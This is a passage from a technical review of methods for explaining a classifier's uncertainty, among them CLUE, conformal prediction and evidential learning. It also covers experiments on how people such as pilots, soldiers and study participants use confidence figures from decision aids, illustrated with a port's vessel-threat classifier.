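3. Add the classifier's uncertainty about $g(z)$ to the distance between $g(z)$ and the original: $\mathcal{L}(z) = H(g(z)) + d(g(z), x_0)$.
4. Adjust the code slightly to reduce this sum, and repeat for up to 35 rounds.
5. Compare the final decoded input with the original. The differences are the explanation.

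If spray hides a vessel's stern in a photograph, for instance, the final picture might show a clear stern with fishing gear, and the changed pixels would mark the stern as the source of the uncertainty. Antorán and colleagues show that changing the pixels directly, though simpler than changing a code, can produce a noisy picture that the network classifies confidently but that looks no clearer to a person.

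In the main experiments, the sum in step 3 had no term to keep the label the same, so for a vessel that could be a warship or a trawler, the search can end at a clear picture of either. Antorán and colleagues get several explanations of one case by starting the search from slightly different codes. A supervisor who saw only one of these explanations could mistake it for a hint about the right label.

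In a test of CLUE, participants had to predict when a network would be unsure. Each saw one uncertain case and one certain case, then judged whether the network would be certain about a third. The cases came from data on law students' academic performance and on criminal reoffending. Ten graduate students in machine learning answered 18 questions for each way of choosing the certain case.

| How the certain case was chosen | Correct predictions |
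|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.2% |
| By a person, from real cases | 62.2% |
| At random | 61.7% |
| One step in the direction that lowers uncertainty fastest | 52.8% |

CLUE's lead is large, but the statistical test assumed that the answers were independent, and Antorán and colleagues concede that they may not be. Simple sensitivity measures (last row) did worse than a random example, which is a reason to be wary of them. The participants predicted whether the network would be uncertain but didn't decide whether to accept its answer, so the study doesn't show that CLUE would reduce misuse or disuse.

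The explanation also depends on the generative model. A small autoencoder cannot reproduce unusual details, so it can turn an uncertain digit into a clear one just by compressing and decoding it. CLUE then marks the details that the autoencoder failed to copy, whether or not they made the classifier uncertain. The problem is harder for a fused classifier, because the decoder has to produce a radar track and a picture that belong to the same boat.

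When a classifier has only a few inputs, replacing selected inputs with values predicted from the others may work better than CLUE. Antorán and colleagues adapted a method that does this. They scored each method on how much uncertainty it removed and how little it changed the input, with 0 as the best score. For model uncertainty on the law-school data, which has four inputs, replacement scored 0.36 and CLUE 0.52. On images of 784 pixels, replacement scored 0.38 and CLUE 0.26. A classifier with three or four sensors, each treated as one input, is closer to the law-school case.

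### Adding up the doubt along a path

CLUE shows what would have to change but not how much of the doubt each input caused. Perez and colleagues calculate this by applying integrated gradients, described earlier, to the entropy instead of the class score.

The method first searches the autoencoder's codes for a reference image that is similar to the original, has the same label and has almost no uncertainty. It then follows a path from the reference's code to the original's code, decoding at each step, and adds a short straight section to correct for what the autoencoder failed to copy. Along the way, it adds up how much each pixel's change raises or lowers the entropy. Because the entropy starts near zero, the pixels' contributions add up to almost all of the uncertainty in the original image.

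For example, when a network could not confidently classify a photograph as a dog or a cat, a map made with ordinary integrated gradients marked a leash and a human hand as sources of the uncertainty.

Perez and colleagues compared methods by blurring the pixels to which each method attributed the most uncertainty and measuring the fall in entropy. For a network that detects smiles, blurring the first 5 per cent of the image (by information content) removed 32 per cent of the entropy with their method and 3 per cent with CLUE. On handwritten digits, the figures were 87 and 29 per cent. But a straight path from a reference like theirs also reached 87 per cent on the digits, compared with 51 per cent from a plain reference, so for simple images the choice of reference accounted for nearly all the improvement.

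These are best-case figures because Perez and colleagues tuned the blur separately for each task. They did this because heavy blurring creates images unlike any in training and lowers every method's score.

Requiring the reference to have the same label removes one ambiguity in CLUE, but it assumes that the label is right. For the boat with the fishing registration, the reference would be a boat that is clearly harmless, so the explanation would attribute the doubt to the radar and camera readings. If the boat is a threat, those readings are correct and the false registration is the problem. Using a reference that is clearly a threat would attribute the doubt to the transponder instead. Since the classifier rates the two labels almost equally, the supervisor should see both explanations.

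### Splitting the disagreement within an ensemble

*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2024) measures uncertainty as the variance across the outputs of an ensemble's members. The method doesn't need a clear case for comparison. It covers only model uncertainty, because the variance is zero when every member gives a probability of 0.5.

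The method first attributes each member's output to the inputs, using any attribution whose credits add up to that output. It then calculates how much each input's credit varies between members, and how the credits for each pair of inputs vary together. For example, if two members divide their outputs between a camera and a radar, the method calculates how much the camera's credit differs between the members, how much the radar's differs, and how the two credits vary together.

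| | Camera's credit | Radar's credit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Variance | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The camera's variance and the radar's variance add up to 1.25, five times the variance of the output. The difference is the joint term. When the camera's credit is 1 above its average, the radar's is 0.5 below, and the reverse, so their covariance is −0.5. It counts twice:

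$$0.25 = \underbrace{1}_{\text{camera}} + \underbrace{0.25}_{\text{radar}} + \underbrace{2 \times (-0.5)}_{\text{joint}}$$

The members differ a good deal in how much they rely on the camera but much less in their outputs, because a member that relies less on the camera relies more on the radar.

Ranking the sensors by variance would put the camera first, with four times the radar's variance, so an engineer might decide to collect more camera data. Suppose the new data leads both members to give the camera a credit of 2. If the radar's credits stay the same, the outputs become 3 and 4, and their variance is still 0.25. If both members instead give the radar a credit of 1.5 and the camera's credits stay as they were, the outputs become 4.5 and 2.5, and the variance rises to 1. The variance falls to zero only if the members agree on both sensors' credits.

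Bley and colleagues offer two ways to shorten the list. One drops the joint terms, leaving 1 for the camera and 0.25 for the radar. The other divides each joint term equally between its two inputs, which gives the camera 0.5 and the radar −0.25. Only the second pair adds up to 0.25, but it makes the radar seem to reduce uncertainty on its own, when it only offsets the camera. The full list has just three numbers for two sensors and six for three, so a display could show all of it.

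Dropping the joint terms nevertheless worked better than sharing them out in their main test. They used seven collections of numerical data, such as house prices and wine ratings, and trained an ensemble of ten networks for each. They removed inputs in order of their estimated contribution to the variance and measured how fast the variance fell. On a scale where lower is better, the average score was 0.269 without the joint terms and 0.284 with them shared out. Estimated Shapley values scored 0.303 and a simple sensitivity measure 0.482, though the Shapley values scored best on one of the seven collections. Bley and colleagues suggest that joint terms describe only cases close to the original one, so they become unreliable as the test removes more inputs.

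In another example, Bley and colleagues trained an ensemble of networks to forecast German electricity prices from past prices, renewable production and demand. The ensemble's variance was high during a storm in February 2020, and some of the strongest joint terms linked high renewable production with low demand around midnight. This suggested that the gap between demand and renewable supply mattered, which neither input measures alone. They interpret the variance as price volatility, but it could equally mean that the 2019 training data contained few days with so much wind.

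They also created model uncertainty on purpose by leaving pictures of people in hats out of the training data for networks that classify faces as male or female. When the networks were tested on people in hats, the explanations attributed much of the uncertainty to the hats, and further training with the missing pictures reduced it. The same happened with glasses. Both results came from the 100 pictures in each test whose uncertainty fell most after the extra training, a selection that favours the method. Even so, the port would want a similar result if a new type of hull appeared.

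*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, a 2026 evaluation framework, argues against judging these methods by one test. It describes how researchers have tested methods by revealing or blurring pixels in one case and resetting inputs to baseline values in another. The evidence above supports using more than one test. CLUE did far better than its rivals at helping people predict a network's uncertainty, yet it scored poorly when Perez and colleagues blurred the pixels it marked. The framework also covers a method that explains data uncertainty by adding a variance output to a trained network and attributing that output to the inputs. This method complements Bley and colleagues'.

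### Explanations that change between runs

Some attribution programs give different results when run twice on the same case. Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, studied several that rely on random sampling. These included LIME, which fits a simple model to a classifier's outputs on randomly altered copies of the case, and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values. The researchers tested them on medical records with eight inputs and artificial data with 100.

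Madaan and colleagues ran the programs 100 times per case and found almost no relation between an input's credit and its stability, although ideally the inputs with the most credit would be the most stable. The average correlations were 0.13 on the medical records and 0.01 on the artificial data. With LIME, about 69 per cent of the medical cases were nearly stable throughout, compared with only 28 per cent of the artificial ones.

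Calculating exact Shapley values for whole sensors removes this source of variation, because it needs no sampling, but variation between trained networks remains. In the ensemble example, the camera's credit of 2 is the average of one network's 3 and the other's 1, so a supervisor who saw only the average wouldn't know that retraining could change it by half. The display could show the range beside the average without extra computation, since the second-order method already computes both networks' credits.

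### A set of labels instead of one

Conformal prediction shows that a classifier is unsure by listing more than one label. Suppose the port needs a list that contains the true label at least 90 per cent of the time. An engineer takes 99 vessels of known type that were not used in training and scores each as 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to its true type. The engineer then finds the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the list for a new vessel includes every label with a probability of at least 0.2. For a vessel with probabilities of 0.55 for "warship", 0.35 for "trawler" and 0.10 for "tug", the list is "warship" and "trawler".

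The guarantee doesn't require a calibrated classifier, but the new vessels must come from the same mix as the 99. It also holds only on average and, as with the port's alerts, a good average can hide poor results in fog. No method can guarantee 90 per cent for every individual case without strong assumptions about the data.

Because missing sensors change the mix of inputs, Moayedikia's method sets a separate threshold for each combination of sensors present. He tested it with a target of 90 per cent on written and spoken digits (AVMNIST), the sentiment of video clips (CMU-MOSEI) and whether passages from TED talks are humorous (UR-FUNNY). The last two combine text, sound and video.

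| Data | Modalities present | True label on list, one threshold | True label on list, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Both | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| | One | 66.7% | 88.9% |
| Sentiment | All three | 87.9% | 88.6% |
| | One or two | 94.3% | 89.6% |
| Humour | All three | 90.2% | 90.7% |
| | One or two | 95.1% | 90.1% |

Separate thresholds keep the lists close to the 90 per cent target. Individual combinations ranged from 88.1 to 90.7 per cent on sentiment and from 87.7 to 92.2 per cent on humour. But the comparison on digits may exaggerate the benefit. A single threshold should reach 90 per cent overall if the calibration and test cases have the same mix of missing modalities. On digits it reached only 74 per cent, so the two mixes evidently differed.

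The lists were also long. On digits they contained an average of 5.65 of the ten possible labels, compared with 1.79 for the single threshold. On humour the average was 1.72 out of two, so at least 72 per cent of the lists contained both "humorous" and "not humorous". A list with both labels is always right, but the supervisor learns from it only that the classifier can't decide.

According to Moayedikia, separate thresholds need about 100 labelled cases for each combination of sensors, or 700 for three sensors. If conditions at the port later change, the guarantee weakens, but he did not measure by how much.

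### Vacuity, or how little evidence there is

The length of a list doesn't show which sensor caused the doubt. Moayedikia's network therefore also calculates an evidence score $e_k$, zero or greater, for each of the $K$ classes from each sensor. This approach is called evidential deep learning. Vacuity is the weight left uncommitted for lack of evidence, much like the "unknown" in Dempster's rule:

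$$u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (e_k + 1)$$

The probability of class $k$ is $(e_k + 1)/S$. To combine two sensors, the network adds their evidence for each class, plus the product of the two amounts divided by $K$. A missing sensor has no evidence and changes nothing. With three classes and invented evidence, this gives:

| Sources | Combined evidence for warship, trawler, tug | Probability of "warship" | Vacuity |
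|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Camera favours "warship" | 12, 0, 0 | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Camera favours "warship", radar favours "trawler" | 12, 12, 0 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Two identical camera frames | 72, 0, 0 | 0.97 | 0.04 |

In the third row, the radar contradicts the camera and the probability of "warship" falls to 0.48. Vacuity also falls, because there is now more evidence in total. This would surprise a supervisor who took vacuity for a general measure of doubt. In the last row, the duplicate frame lowers vacuity to 0.04 because the same evidence is counted twice, as it is with Dempster's rule.

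Moayedikia's list-making rule also uses vacuity in a questionable way. It adds a multiple of the vacuity to every label's score and lists only the labels whose scores are low enough. If the multiple is positive and two vessels have the same probabilities, the vessel whose probabilities rest on less evidence can get the shorter list. The calibration still guarantees the average of 90 per cent.

In his results on the humour data, vacuity followed the presence of text rather than the number of modalities. It was between 0.065 and 0.092 with text, and between 0.189 and 0.196 without it. Text alone had a vacuity of 0.092, about half the 0.190 for sound and video together. Text was also the most useful modality, with an accuracy of 58.8 per cent alone, compared with 55.7 per cent for sound and video together.

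Moayedikia contrasts this with the sentiment data, where he reports that any two modalities had lower vacuity than any one. But in his figures, text alone had a vacuity of 0.242, lower than the 0.278 for sound and video together. Adding sound and video to the text lowered vacuity to 0.173, so the network appeared better informed, but its accuracy stayed at 45.3 per cent.

These figures are averages for combinations of modalities and aren't a test of the separate vacuity that a display would show for each sensor. A missing sensor's vacuity is close to 1 by design, however useful the sensor is, so the supervisor can't use it to decide which missing sensor to restore first. Moayedikia acknowledges that the link between a missing modality and higher uncertainty is a correlation, so restoring the modality might not shorten the list in a given case.

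### Objections to evidential estimates

Critics doubt whether evidential networks measure model uncertainty at all. If they did, their estimates should shrink towards zero as the training set grows. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) tests this with training sets of different sizes. Accuracy improved with more data, but the estimated model uncertainty stayed almost constant.

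A related objection is that the training loss alone doesn't determine a network's estimate of model uncertainty. Moayedikia cites a 2022 result by Bengs and colleagues that networks with different estimates can achieve exactly the same loss. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) examine this problem across classification, regression and counts in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, and conclude that the resulting measures of model uncertainty are relative rather than absolute.

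In Moayedikia's experiments, for example, vacuity with all modalities present was 0.186 on digits, where the network was right 71 per cent of the time, and 0.065 on humour, where it was right 61 per cent. Part of the difference may be genuine, because humour can be ambiguous even with plenty of evidence. But he also penalised misplaced evidence, and the penalty's maximum weight was five times greater on humour than on digits. The two vacuity values therefore don't show which network was better trained for its task.

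Such penalties are hard to set. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that a penalty of this kind is essential for correcting false evidence, but that performance depends heavily on its weight. A network can also stop learning from a training case when it gives that case no evidence for any class, because the signal that would correct the network vanishes. This happened to two of the four training cases in a small demonstration, and a stronger penalty can make it happen to more.

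The main reply is that a rough measure can still be useful. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies evidential learning to users' clicks on ranked results, accepts the theoretical criticism. It cites proofs that training to the optimum would concentrate all the weight on a single set of probabilities and leave no model uncertainty. In practice, stopping training early and adding a penalty that keeps the weight spread out prevent this. The paper therefore treats the resulting measure as a heuristic indication of uncertainty, not an exact quantity.

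That defence supports using vacuity to rank cases from one network, for instance to decide which boats an officer should look at first, provided the port checks that boats with high vacuity are the ones the classifier gets wrong. It doesn't support showing "19 per cent unknown" on a screen. The 90 per cent figure for the lists of labels is more reliable, because it comes from counting outcomes and would hold on average even if the vacuity figures were meaningless.

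## What people do with a confidence figure alone

Even a perfectly calibrated confidence figure does no good if the supervisor reacts to it badly. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested how pilots react to such figures. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator, with a neural-network aid that helped them detect ice on the aircraft and respond to it. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw a continuously updated graph of its confidence.

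The pilots with the graph had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. But a common strategy among these pilots was to reject low-confidence advice every time, even when it was right, according to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024).

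Rejecting every low-confidence label is hard to justify in general. An aid that chooses between two answers picks the more likely one, so if it is calibrated, its confidence never falls below 50 per cent, and always doing the opposite is wrong at least as often as following it. Suppose the port's classifier labels 100 boats "threat" or "harmless". It has high confidence in 80 labels, of which 72 are right, and low confidence in 20, of which 12 are right. A supervisor who accepts every label is right about 84 boats. One who assumes the opposite of every low-confidence label accepts only 8 wrong labels instead of 16, but is right about only 80 boats. This strategy is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong label does more harm than rejecting a right one, or if the supervisor has other evidence about the doubtful boats.

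### Knowing how reliable a combat aid is

Soldiers face a similar problem with combat identification systems, which are meant to prevent friendly fire. An interrogator on the rifle sends a signal to the transponder on another soldier's helmet. A reply identifies a friend, but silence could mean an enemy or a friend whose transponder has failed.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) gave 24 people a simulated version of this task and told half of them how reliable the aid was. They measured reliance by response bias, meaning how readily a participant treated a target as hostile. When the aid's reliability changed, participants who had been told the reliability adjusted their bias more appropriately. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) later studied how to display the reliability.

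People did not use the aid ideally in either experiment. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) cites both as examples of "sluggish beta", a general tendency to move the threshold for an answer in the right direction, but not far enough. Disclosing the aid's reliability can therefore improve how people rely on it and still leave much of its value unused.

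### Colour judgements and the ideal user

Bartlett and McCarley measured how much value people leave unused. In three experiments, 40, 37 and 36 adults at Flinders University in Australia judged which colour was more common in images made of blue and orange dots. Each dot had a 52 per cent chance of being the dominant colour, so the difference was slight. A cover story described the images as samples of a mineral.

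After practising both ways, each participant judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid, and learned after every image whether their answer was right. Participants knew that the aid was right 93 per cent of the time. In the first and third experiments, the aid gave a colour and a rating, such as "Orange 2.14", and participants were told that a higher rating meant the aid was more likely to be right. In the second experiment, it gave only the colour. In the third, participants gained points for right answers and lost points for wrong ones.

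The results were almost the same each time. Participants were right about 84 per cent of the time alone and about 90 per cent with the aid. On average, they would have been right more often if they had always followed the aid.

Bartlett and McCarley calculated how well an ideal user could have done by treating the person and the aid as two sensors with independent errors. An ideal user converts both readings to log-odds and adds them, as in the evidence list for the port. With this aid, a rating of $x$ corresponds to a likelihood ratio of $e^{3x}$. A rating of 0.3 favours the aid's colour by 2.5 to 1, a rating of 1 by 20 to 1, and a rating of 2.14 by about 600 to 1.

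Suppose a participant's own impression favours blue by 7 to 1. If the aid outputs "Orange 0.3", the combined evidence still favours blue by nearly 3 to 1, so the participant should override the aid. If it outputs "Orange 1.0", the combined evidence favours orange by nearly 3 to 1, so the participant should accept the aid's answer.

The ideal user's sensitivity to the difference between orange and blue images is

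$$d'_{\text{ideal}} = \sqrt{d'^2_{\text{person}} + d'^2_{\text{aid}}}$$

The aid's sensitivity was 3. A person with a sensitivity of 2, close to the participants' average, could reach 3.6 with its help and be right about 96 per cent of the time. Someone who weighted the aid and their own judgement equally, rather than ideally, would still reach 3.5.

Bartlett and McCarley compared the participants with seven strategies. The table pools all three experiments and shows how far each strategy's predicted sensitivity is above or below the participants' actual sensitivity.

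| Strategy | Predicted minus actual sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Weight own impression and the aid's rating by their accuracy (ideal) | +1.00 |
| Give both equal weight | +0.92 |
| Ignore the rating, but shift own threshold by the right amount | +0.69 |
| Answer "orange" if either source favours it | +0.46 |
| Leave every decision to the more accurate of the two | +0.29 |
| When they disagree, follow the aid at random 93% of the time | +0.11 |
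| When they disagree, toss a coin | −0.27 |

Participants did better than a coin toss but worse than most of the other strategies. Random deference matched their performance most closely, and Bartlett and McCarley suggest that designers use it to predict roughly how well people will do with an aid. Random deference doesn't describe how the participants decided, though, because their response bias after each answer from the aid was much less extreme than it predicts.

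A sluggish threshold, one that shifts less than it should, fits better. Since the aid was right 93 per cent of the time, a user without ratings should override it only when their own impression favours the other colour by more than about 13 to 1. The fitted thresholds correspond to odds of roughly 3.5 to 1, so participants were too ready to override an aid that was better informed than they were.

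Another explanation fits the data equally well. Each participant might defer to the aid at a fixed personal rate, however strong their own impression is. This would require the rates to be spread evenly from never to always. Bartlett and McCarley find such an even spread implausible, but they can't rule it out with their data. They propose testing this by varying how clear the images are, because a person with a sluggish threshold, unlike one with a fixed rate, would override the aid more often when an image is clear.

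### Did the ratings really make no difference?

With ratings, the aid raised sensitivity by 0.48 in the first experiment and 0.58 in the third, compared with 0.55 without ratings. The ratings therefore brought no visible benefit, but the comparison was less able to detect one than it appears.

Even an ideal user would have gained little from the ratings. In the table, an ideal user who uses the ratings and one who ignores them but does everything else perfectly differ by 0.31. That is about one percentage point of accuracy, because an aid that is right 93 per cent of the time leaves few errors to catch. The 95 per cent interval for the difference between the first two experiments runs from a loss of 0.41 with ratings to a gain of 0.27, so it barely excludes a gain as large as the ideal user's and includes one half that size.

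But the participants were so far from ideal that even a crude rule would have helped them. Bartlett and McCarley mention one such rule, following the aid when its rating is high and overriding it otherwise. Suppose a participant follows every rating above 0.5 and decides by eye for the rest. About 86 per cent of ratings are above 0.5, and nearly all of those answers are right. If the participant judges 84 per cent of the remaining images correctly, overall accuracy is between 95 and 96 per cent, far above the 90 per cent that participants actually achieved. In the experiments, people on average did not find a rule this good, even with feedback after every image.

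One possible reason is that a rating like 2.14 means nothing to most people. *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence in an Aided Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2019) tested this in three later experiments with the same colour task and a 93 per cent reliable aid. The experiments compared the raw rating with a likelihood ratio and a confidence rating, and also tried confidence in words, with and without a graphic. Performance was similar in every format and matched some of the least efficient strategies.

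The likelihood ratio is exactly the number that an ideal user needs, yet showing it didn't help, so turning a score into a percentage may not fix a display either. Bartlett and McCarley suggested in 2017 that people avoid the effort of reading and remembering a number for each image, but they did not test this directly. The points in their third experiment might have encouraged more effort, but they produced no clear improvement over the first experiment.

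People sometimes use such estimates. Hoenig and Stephens (2019), in *Decision Making Using Automated Estimates in the Classification of Novel Stimuli*, trained participants to recognise two groups of unfamiliar shapes and then asked them to classify variations. A display showed how likely each shape was to belong to either group. Participants combined this estimate with what they saw, and they relied on it more as uncertainty increased. They were right to rely on it more, but that doesn't mean they used it well. Bartlett and McCarley's participants also moved towards the aid's answer, but by the wrong amount.

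### Showing uncertainty in the picture

People have to divide their attention between the picture and a number beside it, so designers have tried to build the uncertainty into the picture itself. Finger and Bisantz (2002) did this for a radar task in which people had to identify contacts as friendly or hostile. They blended or degraded each contact's icon to show how uncertain its identity was. Participants who saw only these icons did at least as well as those who also saw numerical probabilities.

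Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues (2014), in *Visualizing Uncertainty*, explain such results by how well the display matches the problem. If the question is where something is, the display should show the uncertainty as an area on the map, so that nobody has to translate numbers into positions. If the question is when something will happen, the display should show time. They cite an earlier experiment on predicting when a ship would reach a pier, in which an animation helped under the most difficult conditions but numbers and spatial displays did not.

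Their own experiment used a submarine task. Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but not its range, course or speed, so many tracks can fit the same data. Fifteen officers who taught at the US Submarine School had to manoeuvre a simulated submarine and decide when they knew a contact's position well enough to hit it with a torpedo. Seven taught skills this task requires, and the other eight taught subjects such as navigation. Each officer worked on one problem with a table of possible solutions and another with the possibilities drawn on the displays.

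The reported hit rate was 80 per cent with the drawings and 62 per cent with the table. Experts did equally well with both, at 84 per cent overall. Non-experts hit 54 per cent overall but 75 per cent with the drawings, much closer to the experts' rate. The officers talked aloud while they worked, and 31 per cent of their remarks described mental calculations when they used the table, compared with 27 per cent when they used the drawings.

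These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Fifteen officers with two problems each would make 30 attempts, but Kirschenbaum and colleagues report 27 hits and 10 misses, a total of 37. They also report a chi-squared value of 6.5 for the difference between the displays, which would be statistically significant. But an ordinary chi-squared test on hit rates of 80 and 62 per cent gives only about 1.5 with 37 attempts, and less with 30, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

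The drawings also contained more information than the table. Kirschenbaum and colleagues acknowledge that one drawing graded every possible solution, while the table listed only the most likely ones. If the non-experts did improve, the extra information may have helped them as much as the format did.

In a more recent experiment, the estimate appeared directly above the target. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, tested 36 active-duty US soldiers in virtual reality and analysed data from 29. A figure in uniform walked towards the participant from 50 or 75 metres away. The participant had to decide from the camouflage pattern whether the figure was a friend or an enemy, while also watching nearby windows for civilians.

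In one condition, the software drew only a box around the figure. In the other two, it added an estimate of how likely the figure was to be an enemy, either as a bar that filled up or as a row of ten dots. The dots were based on research suggesting that people understand "8 out of 10" better than a percentage. The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure approached.

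Gardony and colleagues found little evidence that either display changed the overall error rate, although they had predicted that the estimates would improve accuracy and that the dots would work best. Distance and camouflage affected the error rate much more. Participants misjudged about 40 per cent of the distant figures and 30 per cent of the near ones.

The displays did seem to change one pattern. With the box alone, participants were cautious about calling a clearly patterned figure an enemy, so their "enemy" answers were right more often than their "friend" answers. For distant figures, this difference disappeared with both the bar and the dots. Gardony and colleagues take this as a sign that soldiers trust the estimate more when they can't see well.

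That may be right, but in this case more trust was not an improvement. With the box alone, an estimated 18 per cent of the distant, clearly patterned figures that participants called enemies were actually friends. With the dots, the share was 33 per cent. Errors in "friend" answers hardly changed. The difference between the two kinds of answer therefore disappeared because "enemy" answers got worse, which in the field would mean more friendly fire. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the increase could be due to chance. (The published figure for the bar, 39 per cent, lies outside its own range of 1 to 22 per cent and is evidently a misprint.)

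Timing may have contributed. The estimate was least accurate when the figure was far away, and many participants probably answered before it had improved much. They took 3.3 seconds on average, partly because the experiment rewarded speed. A supervisor who relies on a display most when the target is distant may be relying on it when the sensors also have the least information.

### When the confidence itself is wrong

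All these displays can do harm if the confidence figure behind them is wrong, as it was at the port in fog. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether people notice such errors and what happens when someone points them out.

In two online experiments with 126 people each, participants judged whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They gave an answer, saw an AI system's answer and confidence, and then made a final choice. The system was right 70 per cent of the time for all participants, slightly more than the 65 per cent that people achieved alone. Only its average confidence differed between the three groups of 42, at 60, 70 and 80 per cent.

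Everyone started with ten practice photographs. In the first experiment, participants received no feedback on them. In the second, they read a statement that the system was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and they learned after each practice photograph whether they had been right. After practice, they rated their trust in the system and judged its calibration themselves. They then classified 30 more photographs without feedback.

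| Average confidence | Judged calibration correctly, untold | Judged calibration correctly, told | Gain in accuracy, untold | Gain in accuracy, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 29% | 76% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | – | – | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 26% | 74% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

Without help, only 12 of 42 participants noticed that the system was underconfident, and only 11 of 42 noticed that it was overconfident. Most thought its confidence was about right. This isn't surprising, since they had no feedback and could compare the system's answers only with their own. Even with feedback, they couldn't have detected a gap of ten percentage points from ten photographs, because it amounts to one extra error. The improvement in the second experiment therefore shows mainly that most people had read and believed the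 statement.

Participants who weren't told that the system's confidence was inaccurate behaved as if it were accurate. When the system was overconfident, they accepted wrong answers more often, and the misuse rate rose from 28 to 41 per cent. When it was underconfident, the disuse rate rose from 73 to 83 per cent. These differences are more informative than the levels, which depend on how Li and colleagues counted cases. Both overconfidence and underconfidence removed much of the benefit of working with the system.

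Telling people that the system was overconfident reduced misuse from 41 to 32 per cent but raised disuse from 73 to 80 per cent. The two effects largely cancelled out, and the small increase in the accuracy gain was not statistically significant. Telling people that the other system was underconfident changed neither rate significantly, though it gave them good reason to accept more of that system's answers.

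Trust explains part of this. After reading that the system's confidence was wrong, participants reasonably trusted that confidence less. But they also trusted the accuracy of its answers less, even though the accuracy hadn't changed. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI system as they would a coworker, who can seem arrogant when overconfident or unskilled when lacking confidence.

The wording of the statement could more simply explain some of the overcorrection. It illustrated overconfidence with a system that reports 90 per cent confidence and is right 70 per cent of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Participants who took the example literally would have discounted the confidence too heavily. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the statement from that of the feedback, because participants received both or neither.

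For the port, the comparison within each experiment matters more than the warning. The three groups worked with equally accurate systems, but the group that saw an average confidence of 70 per cent gained about five points more than the others. A supervisor who is warned that the figure is too high in fog must still work out by how much. Recalibrating the figure for fog would correct it in advance, and these results suggest that this would help more than a warning. However, Li and colleagues controlled only the average confidence, so they did not test whether people benefit from a figure that is accurate in each condition.

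### Why the results conflict

The experiments disagree partly because they changed different things. Kirschenbaum and colleagues compared two ways of showing uncertainty but did not test leaving it out. Gardony and colleagues added a threat estimate to a box that gave no advice, so any effect could come from the advice rather than from its uncertainty. Li and colleagues varied whether the average confidence was accurate. Only the icing and colour experiments tested whether case-by-case confidence helps someone who already has advice and knows how reliable it is, and they found opposite results.

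Research on alarms is divided on the same question. Some experiments found that people do better with graded warnings, such as "potentially too high" and "too high", than with a simple alarm, but Bartlett and McCarley list others that found no benefit. Tatasciore and colleagues report that, in a task with uncrewed vehicles, people relied less on advice marked as lower-confidence but were no more accurate overall.

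Researchers have tested several possible explanations within the colour task. Changing the format of the confidence figure or awarding points made no difference, but the aid's accuracy did. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a thesis that McCarley supervised, found that people did better with aids that were 85 or 96 per cent reliable than with one that was 60 per cent reliable. They came closest to ideal use with the least reliable aid, but only because the ideal user mostly ignores a poor aid. These results concern how well people use an aid's advice, so they don't show whether confidence figures become more useful when the aid is worse.

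Confidence figures plausibly help more when the aid is less accurate, because the aid then makes more errors for the figure to flag. Results from two tasks fit this idea. With the city photographs, the person and the system had similar accuracy, and with an accurate average confidence the two together reached roughly 77 per cent, more than either alone. In the colour task, the aid was much better than the person, and the pair did worse than the aid alone. But the tasks differ in too many other ways for this comparison to test the idea.

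The effects of other differences between the cockpit and the colour task remain untested. Pilots could watch how the aircraft responded and reverse a decision, whereas participants in the colour task gave a single answer each time. The pilots also saw how the aid's confidence changed over time, which might have warned them that a situation was getting worse. They were instructors with years of experience, while the colour task participants were adults recruited at a university for a 45-minute session. The stakes also differed, since a stall, even in a simulator, is more serious than a wrong answer about coloured dots.

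Bartlett and McCarley also left open whether instruction would help. Researchers could test this with the colour task by teaching half of the participants to follow the aid when its rating is above 0.5 and to rely on their own judgement otherwise. If those participants got close to 95 per cent right, the main obstacle would be not knowing how to use the rating. If they stayed near 90 per cent, it would more likely be reluctance to give up their own judgement.

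## What people do when shown the sensor evidence

A supervisor who sees only "threat, 0.73" has nothing to compare the number with. If the display also shows the radar track, the age of the data or the classification from the camera alone, the supervisor can check them against information the classifier doesn't have, such as a regatta that weekend. Researchers have tested several such displays, mostly on small groups. People who saw more of the evidence generally accepted more of the classifier's correct answers, but there is much less sign that they caught more of its wrong ones.

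### Sensor values beside a suggested class

*Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain* (Chan, 2017) reviews a 2014 experiment in which Helldin and colleagues gave fighter pilots three displays for classifying objects. The first display showed only text about the object. The second added the software's suggested class. The third also plotted the sensor values behind the suggestion, alongside historic values and their uncertainty.

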